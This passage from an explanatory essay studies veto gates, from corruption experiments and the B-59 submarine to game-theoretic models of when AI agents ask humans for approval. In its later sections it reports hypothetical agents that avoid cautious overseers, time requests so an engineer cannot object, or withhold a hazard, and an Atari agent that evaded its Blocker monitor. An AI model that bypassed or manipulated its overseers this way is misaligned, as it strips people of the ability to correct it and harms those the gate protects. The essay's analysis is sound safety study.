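The records of how each pair reached its decision show that almost the whole increase in corruption came from officials who objected at first and then gave up their veto. In the version with full bribes, the two officials disagreed at first in 32% of deals. Each of those deals would have failed if the objecting official had held out, but 73% of them ended in the corrupt favour. In the version with split bribes, the officials disagreed at first in 39% of deals, and 53% of those ended corruptly. If every first objection had stood, the corruption rates would have been 24% and 22%, close to the 25% for officials acting alone.

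The messages, which Schikora sorted into 132 statements, suggest why. More than half were about how to keep the bribes coming, such as "Let us cooperate, otherwise we won't get any profit". Only 12% mentioned the harm to other people, and in most of those conversations the reply was about future profits. Pairs also delivered the favour more often than single officials did after a large bribe and, it seems, somewhat less often after a small one, which taught the firm to pay more. Schikora concludes that pairs were better than single officials at making money, which in this game they did through corruption.

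After subtracting the harm from other people's deals, participants as a whole earned an average of €13.13 when each official acted alone with one firm, but €7.32 when officials decided in pairs with full bribes.

### Whether the partners can talk

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared individuals with groups in Germany and China. Groups were more corrupt in both countries, whether they were offering the bribe or receiving it, except that German women behaved less corruptly in groups than alone. The replication data (Li, Bühren and Frank, *Converted data*, 2015) cover 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai.

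In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) required two people on the paying side to agree before sending a bribe. This made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noticed that partners could talk to each other in the two experiments where corruption rose, but not in the one where it fell. Which side of the deal a group was on can't be the whole explanation, because groups on the paying side were also more corrupt in the study by Frank and colleagues. But the experiments differ in other ways, so Horten directly tested the effect of talking. Pairs of officials decided whether to accept a bribe that neither would get unless both said yes. The game's two versions differed only in whether the officials could chat for 30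 seconds before deciding.

Without the chat, each official accepted half of the bribes, and both accepted a quarter of them, as independent decisions would produce. With the chat, each official accepted 52%, but both accepted 41%. Talking barely changed how willing each person was to take a bribe, but it raised how often the two gave the same answer from 50% to 79%. They also agreed to refuse more often, but this added no protection because one refusal was already enough to block a bribe. Two vetoes therefore give less protection when their holders give the same answer more often.

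Horten's study is a student's seminar paper and is weak evidence on its own. The 177 participants played for snacks, and the harm to society was the experimenter tearing up a blank sheet of paper.

Games like these can show that a second veto doesn't always reduce corruption, and how it fails, but they can't measure how often a company's own engineers would give way. The players were mostly students who risked neither a job nor a prosecution. Real colleagues could be more careful because they do face those risks, or less careful because they are friends and have far more than a minute to talk. Schikora's officials also both profited from the deal. His result is a warning about two approvers who share a bonus, but it is much weaker evidence about a second approver who gains nothing, such as an auditor whom the audited firm neither chooses nor pays.

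### A veto that changes nothing

A second veto can also be useless even when nobody makes mistakes or takes bribes. Tsebelis proves that adding a veto player makes no difference if her preferences lie between those of the existing veto players, who in his term "absorb" her.

One engineer wants to delete 20% of the customer records and another wants to delete 60%. Nothing is deleted unless both approve. The cautious engineer accepts any share up to 40%, twice what she wants, and the permissive one would accept all of those too. If a third engineer who wants to delete 40% also gets a veto, she accepts anything up to 80%, so she approves every request that the other two approve and her veto never has any effect.

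The proof works for any status quo. Suppose the two original engineers both prefer some new outcome to the status quo. Then both of their ideal shares lie on the new outcome's side of the halfway point between it and the status quo. Any ideal share between theirs is also on that side, so an engineer who holds it prefers the new outcome too. The same argument holds when the engineers care about several things at once, such as how many records to delete and how long to keep a backup. Three engineers' ideal outcomes then form a triangle, and a fourth engineer whose ideal lies inside it would not block any change that the other three all prefer. The result depends on each engineer always preferring whichever outcome is closer to her ideal.

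In France, for example, the president has to sign government ordinances, so he can veto them. When he belongs to the parliamentary majority, this veto hardly matters. François Mitterrand, a Socialist, refused to sign the ordinances of a right-wing majority. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

Sah and Stiglitz's second reviewer wants exactly what the first one wants but is still useful, because their reviewers make mistakes. Tsebelis's veto players know what each proposal would do, so a second one with the same preferences adds nothing. A company can therefore have two separate reasons to add a veto holder. It may want somebody who notices different things, or somebody who speaks for an interest that no current veto holder represents, such as the customers'. A colleague from the same team who has the same bonus and sees the same screen serves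 neither purpose.

The same reasoning applies when the agent tailors its request to whoever must approve it. An engineer who wants to delete 40% of the records will let such an agent delete 80%. Adding a second veto holder who wants to delete 50% doesn't change that, but adding one who wants to delete 20% limits the agent to 40%.

### Three officers on a submarine

The most famous story about an extra veto comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American warships were trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, briefly believed that war had begun. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was also aboard, and in the popular version, he saved the world by refusing his consent to fire the torpedo.

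The accounts disagree about whether Savitsky needed Arkhipov's consent. Peace News states that Savitsky could not fire unless both Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, agreed, and that Arkhipov refused. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) reports that Maslennikov agreed with the captain and that their two approvals would normally have been enough. On this account, Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be on board.

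Both versions go further than the account they are based on, which Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on B-59, gave in a book by Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. Orlov recalled that Savitsky shouted that they would blast the Americans and die, but then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. In this account, Savitsky sounds like a captain taking advice. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that published a translation, calls Orlov's description of the torpedo order controversial.

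Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, gave the National Security Archive a different account in 2012. In his version, B-59 was already on the surface. Savitsky thought the Americans were attacking and ordered an urgent dive and preparation of the nuclear torpedo. He could not get down quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the conning tower's narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling. He called the captain back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Ketov was not on B-59, so he must have heard this from somebody else.

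If the launch did need three consents, and the captain and the political officer both wanted to fire, then Arkhipov's veto mattered in Tsebelis's sense, because his preference lay outside the range of theirs. Had he agreed with them, requiring three officers' consent would have given no more protection than requiring two, just as a Minuteman crew's second key adds no protection if both officers want to launch.

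If there was no such rule, Arkhipov had no veto and stopped the launch by persuasion. Ketov's version fits Sah and Stiglitz better than Tsebelis, because Arkhipov helped by seeing something the captain had missed. The reverse happened in Munich, where people were talked out of vetoes they really held in a minute's conversation. We can't tell from the surviving accounts which version is right, so B-59 is poor evidence that a third formal veto prevented a nuclear war.

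### The two-person check in the AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second person for one use of AI, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

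This is a consent gate with two vetoes, and it protects the person the system has identified, not the organisation that wants to act. The word "separately" implies some independence, but the article doesn't require the two people to use different evidence. If both compare the same blurred image with the same photograph, both may well mistake a close lookalike for the right person. The Act's preamble adds that the two may work for the same organisation, that one may be the system's operator, and that it could be enough for the system to log their checks automatically. An operator under pressure to produce arrests and a colleague in the same office could therefore satisfy the rule.

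This requirement now applies from 2 December 2027, like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems of this type. But EU or national law can waive it as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, and the people checking it are more likely than elsewhere to have the same employer and the same target.

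## Whether an automated agent has reason to ask

When the company's approval rules don't cover an action, the engineer has a say only if the agent asks her. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task has a reason not to ask, because she might refuse. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Since 2016, researchers have also studied a more promising kind of agent that aims to do what is best for the person it serves but is unsure what that is.

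### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering a single action. The human knows what the action is worth to her, while the robot has only a rough idea. The robot can do one of three things:

- *Act* without giving her a chance to object.
- *Stop*, which is worth 0.
- *Wait*, which means telling her what it plans to do and letting her allow or refuse it. A refusal is also worth 0.

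The robot chooses whatever it expects to be worth most to the human. In this game she is both the principal and the veto holder, so we first assume that the engineer wants exactly what the company wants.

Suppose the agent estimates that a deletion has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the company and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Deleting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so without the engineer, the agent should not delete. If she never makes a mistake, she will approve the deletion only when it is good, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

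If the agent is more confident and puts the chances at 95% and 5%, acting is worth 8.5 and asking first is worth 9.5. It should still ask, but the company gains only 1 from asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a faultless human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. Its advantage over the robot's next best choice is

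min{ P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0] },

where *U* is what the action is worth to the human. The first term is the average gain from good actions, which the robot would lose by stopping. The second is the average harm from bad ones, which it would cause by acting. In the two examples, the smaller term is 6 and 1.

This works because the robot learns something from her answer. If she approved and refused at random, the robot would do at least as well by picking the better of acting and stopping itself. A robot that already knows what the action is worth learns nothing from her answer either. It loses nothing by asking a human who is never wrong, but it has a reason to avoid one who might be. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reproduces the original results with machine learning models that, unlike the 2016 robot, learn what the human wants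 from her preferences.

### Mistakes and other interests

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler could not judge whether something was wrong, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

Most veto holders fall somewhere between the toddler and the faultless human. If the engineer gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the deletion is good or bad, waiting in the second example is worth

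0.95 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.05 × *e* × 20 = 9.5 − 10.5*e*.

Waiting is worth more than the 8.5 from acting only if *e* is below about 9.5%. In the first example, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e*, so the agent should ask anyone who is wrong less than about 43% of the time. An unsure agent therefore has reason to ask a much less reliable veto holder than a confident agent does.

| Who answers the request | Waiting is worth, if 60% likely to be good | Waiting is worth, if 95% likely to be good |
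|---|---|---|
| An engineer who is never wrong | 6 | 9.5 |
| An engineer who is wrong 10% of the time | 4.6 | 8.45 |
| An engineer who refuses every bad deletion and 20% of good ones | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| An engineer who approves everything | −2 | 8.5 |
| *Nobody: the agent decides alone* | *0 (it stops)* | *8.5 (it acts)* |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a human whose error rate differs between good and bad actions. Its calculation implies that asking beats acting when the harm the human prevents outweighs the value of the good actions she blocks. This is the company's test for a gate, except that it leaves out the cost of her time. The agent is therefore repeating the company's calculation for a single action, using its own estimates. In the second example, the engineer has to catch 9.5% of bad deletions for every 1% of good ones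 she refuses. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would meet that standard only if they refused fewer than 1.4% of the good ones.

Wängberg and colleagues also show that a person who sometimes errs is mathematically the same as a rational person who sometimes wants the opposite. For the agent, only the engineer's rates of wrong answers matter, not whether she is tired, afraid of blame or holding out for a transfer.

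So the third engineer in the table may be over-cautious to protect herself. She never lets a bad deletion through, but she refuses so many good ones that waiting for her answer is worth 7.6, while acting without asking is worth 8.5. An agent that serves only the company and has its numbers right has a reason not to ask her. It would ask her if she refused no more than about 10% of good deletions.

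The engineer who approves everything gives the agent no reason to ask, because waiting for her is worth the same as acting without her. If asking takes any time, the agent does better to skip her too. The agent therefore has the most reason to avoid veto holders who refuse, including some who are doing their job. If an engineer refuses a deletion to protect customers, as the company appointed her to do, an agent that counts only the company's gains will record the refusal as an error and learn to avoid her.

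### When the agent's estimate is wrong

However, the agent may be mistaken about the odds. Suppose it puts the chance of a good deletion at 95% when it is really 60%. Acting is then worth −2 on average, whereas asking the over-cautious engineer would have been worth 4.8. Skipping her leaves the company 6.8 worse off when the agent is wrong in this way, and 0.9 better off when the agent is right. Requiring the agent to always ask is better for the company if the agent makes this mistake more than about 12% of the time.

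The agent is probably also more likely to skip asking when it is wrong. It doesn't ask the engineer when an action looks safe, and an action can look safe because the agent has overlooked something. Her refusals can also look like mistakes when she has reasons the agent can't see, such as a contract that requires the company to keep the records. After a few such refusals, the agent may conclude that she isn't worth asking.

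In 2018, Ryan Carey gave examples in which a programmer's error about what people might want removes the agent's reason to obey a shutdown command. He argued for designs that need only one small component to be correct, rather than everything the agent believes. A gate enforced outside the agent is one such component.

An agent might also treat its goal as settled, so that no answer from the engineer could teach it anything. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that such an agent will see a human veto only as a constant risk that somebody will cancel the goal. This holds even if the goal is benevolent. An agent that wants people to be well off has a reason not to harm them, but it can reduce refusals without harming anyone, for example by sending requests when the engineer is too busy to object.

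Even if influencing the engineer harmed her, the harm might barely affect the agent's decision. Suppose the agent's goal is the total welfare of a million customers, and she is one of them. Her welfare is then a millionth of the total, so on Clark's assumptions the agent has reason to win her over whenever this secures more than a millionth of the goal. One of those assumptions is that the agent places no value on having its mistakes corrected. An agent that expected to need correction would have reason to keep her veto working. Clark's argument is theoretical, and he grants that researchers disagree about whether real systems hold their goals in this way.

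Clark's argument also leaves out agents with incomplete preferences, which do not rank some outcomes against each other. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents that have no preference between an early and a late shutdown, so that they would not give anything up to avoid either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses shutdown in a similar way. The aim is an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks the off switch nor causes anyone to press it, and that otherwise does its work well.

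### When each side knows something the other does not

The human in the original game knows everything the robot knows. An engineer rarely knows everything her agent knows, because it has usually read more of the code and logs than she has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each side some information that the other lacks. It keeps the assumptions that both want the same thing and that the human reasons perfectly, and finds that the agent should still sometimes act without asking.

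In one of their examples, a user wants an agent to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent does not. The agent has a piece of code that works on only one of the two versions. It can see which, but she can't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
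|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where a crash is a serious risk, and approve on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the agent runs the code for 1.0 without asking, since that code can at worst fail harmlessly, and asks only about the code for 2.0.

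If the agent could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the human without loss. This is a good argument for including the agent's evidence in the request. But they also find cases where an agent that can send a slightly longer message asks less often, so a partial explanation may not help.

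Giving the human more information can have the same effect. In a second version of the example, the user's system is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B:

| User's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always ask. She approves when the version is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which is worth 1 on average. If she can see the whole number, the agent should run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which is worth 4/3.

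The agent asks the better-informed user less often because she can now learn more from each request. When it asks, she can infer that the code is type B, so she knows to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on 1.1. If the agent asked about both types, she couldn't tell them apart, and the average would be only 7/6. The drawback is that type A code sometimes runs on version 1.1, where she would have refused it had she known.

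A company that measures safety by how often its agent asks could therefore overestimate or underestimate how safe the agent is. The example also depends on the two sides wanting the same thing. If the agent wanted something else, its decision to run type A without asking would not be reassuring.

### An agent that keeps quiet about a hazard

The agent may also know that an action is dangerous and still have no reason to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that is about to make a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the load will probably fall. The operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard. To her, the grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, so she expects an average of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840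 = +49.

If the robot asked, she would tell it to go ahead. Asking would lose time worth 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack comes down. The robot in this model has the same objective as the operator, but it can only go ahead or ask, and cannot cancel the grab on its own.

The accident would not happen if the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because she would then treat a request as a warning and stop the grab. On Tong's figures, that understanding is worth an average of 96 per grab, even though the robot is only 50% sure that she has these values. Tong also gives a software version, in which a coding agent finds a hidden bug that its non-technical boss cannot spot.

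The operator may learn over repeated rounds, either from accidents or because the robot asks now so that she looks more closely next time. But an agent that asks about everything can't warn anyone just by asking. A company that also wants approval for routine actions should give the agent a separate way to report that something is wrong.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the Off-Switch Game to a long series of decisions. At each step, the agent chooses to *play*, carrying out its intended action, or to *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. She can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and she oversees, so the agent controls whether she can veto an action at all. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to study what would make an agent ask when nothing forces it to.

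They then look for conditions under which more autonomy for the agent does not hurt the human. Each side's total value has to split into a shared part and a private part:

*V*(agent) = *Φ* + *U*(agent), and *V*(human) = *Φ* + *U*(human).

The shared part *Φ* depends on what both sides do, while each side's private part depends only on what the other side does. Overman and Bayati also require that the human's private part not fall when the agent plays instead of asking, which means she must not benefit from being asked for its own sake. They call this the ask-burden assumption.

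Suppose the agent gains by playing at some point where it used to ask. The private part of its payoff depends only on the human's behaviour, which hasn't changed, so the gain must come from *Φ*. The human gets the same increase in *Φ*, and by assumption the private part of her payoff does not fall, so she can't be worse off.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human identical rewards, but this assumes that their interests never conflict. Overman and Bayati show that if each side's reward differs from a common one by at most *κ* per step, then when the agent gains by switching to playing, the human loses at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With *γ* at 0.99, that is 400*κ*. The actual loss may be smaller, but under this bound a small private interest could still do a lot of damage over many steps.

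An engineer who uses requests to bargain for favours violates the ask-burden assumption, because she gains from being asked. The theorem also protects only the person who holds the veto, not a principal who is outside the two-player game. If the engineer's bonus rises with every deletion, she and the agent may both be better off when it stops asking, while the company loses its records.

Overman and Bayati first tested the idea in a small grid world. They trained an agent to find an efficient route to a goal, then put lava across the route in three places. The agent learned when to ask, and a simulated human separately learned when to oversee. The human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so when she intervened, the program picked a random safe move. The share of violations fell from about 15% to zero, and by the end the two were asking and overseeing at about 28% of steps, down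 from about half at the start.

In a more realistic test, the agent used software tools on a user's behalf, with instructions that left out something important. In one scenario it had to give guests access to a smart lock without a clear guest list. Overman and Bayati built 144 such scenarios and trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one in the human's role. On average over ten training runs, the results were as follows:

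| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asked | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversaw | 99.8% | 2.7% |

This shows that two models with the same reward can learn to save their attention for risky steps, but as Overman and Bayati acknowledge, it is not evidence about people. The test also made a risky step safe whenever the agent asked and the other model oversaw. Real reviewers miss things, and the Off-Switch Game shows that an agent has less reason to ask when they do.

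### Vetoes during training

An agent can also learn from vetoes. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake would hurt somebody. So a person watched the program play a video game and blocked any disastrous move before it took effect. The program received a penalty for each blocked move.

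The researchers used three Atari games and chose their own definitions of disaster: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. Saunders and Sastry did the watching themselves for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. A move went ahead unless they stopped it, and they had less than a second on average to object. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over the watching with the game at full speed.

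In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, there were no disasters with the gate in place, while programs that were penalized but not blocked never stopped causing them. Even a program that had mastered *Pong* attempted the forbidden move about once in 100 episodes, apparently because it kept forgetting what it had learned, so the gate was still needed.

The failure came in *Road Runner*, where a program could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the program learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training had included nothing like this, and it did not intervene. The program found this tactic by trying many things and keeping what scored well, without any plan to deceive anyone.

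Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data, which cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. With no oversight, the rate was 0.005.

They also worked out how much human time the method needs:

time = seconds per decision × frames per disaster × disasters needed for training.

For *Pong* this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The program attempted disasters often at first, so examples were quick to collect. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted only about one in 100,000 frames, and collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year. Each example therefore takes more human time to collect as the agent improves. One remedy they suggested was to have the agent seek out disasters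 early, while a person is watching.

Recent work mostly tries to automate more of the watcher's job. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which trains physical robots, notes that earlier methods generally relied on a person to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It uses a second program to decide when to step in and to supply the correction, and keeps human takeover as a backstop. Because the second program learns alongside the robot, this might help with the *Road Runner* problem, where the Blocker had stopped learning by the time the agent found a way around it.

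*StepSafe* (2026) addresses when to stop a language-model agent. Existing monitors learn whether an action is unsafe, but not when the danger first became visible or the last step at which stopping would have prevented the harm. Saunders and colleagues had avoided this problem by choosing only disasters that a person could avert at the last moment. *StepSafe* trains a monitor to make a decision at every step and to recognize when it should not intervene.

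*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trains the agent to ask. It sorts users' requests into harmless, malicious and sensitive ones. A sensitive request is innocent in itself but involves a service or action that calls for extra care, so the agent must get the user's explicit confirmation before proceeding. The agent asks without first working out whether the user is worth asking, so it has no reason to skip an over-cautious user. But it may fail to ask in situations unlike those in training, and the user who confirms the action is the same person who wanted the task done.

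All of these methods also depend on whose vetoes the agent learns from. Saunders and colleagues defined a disaster as whatever the overseer found unacceptable, which was safe enough when the overseers were the researchers and nothing was at stake. If the company trained a Blocker on the decisions of an engineer who refuses good deletions to avoid blame, the Blocker would learn to refuse them too. Saunders and colleagues found that their *Pong* Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with. A Blocker trained on the engineer's decisions could likewise apply her self-interested vetoes to agents she had never supervised, even after she left.
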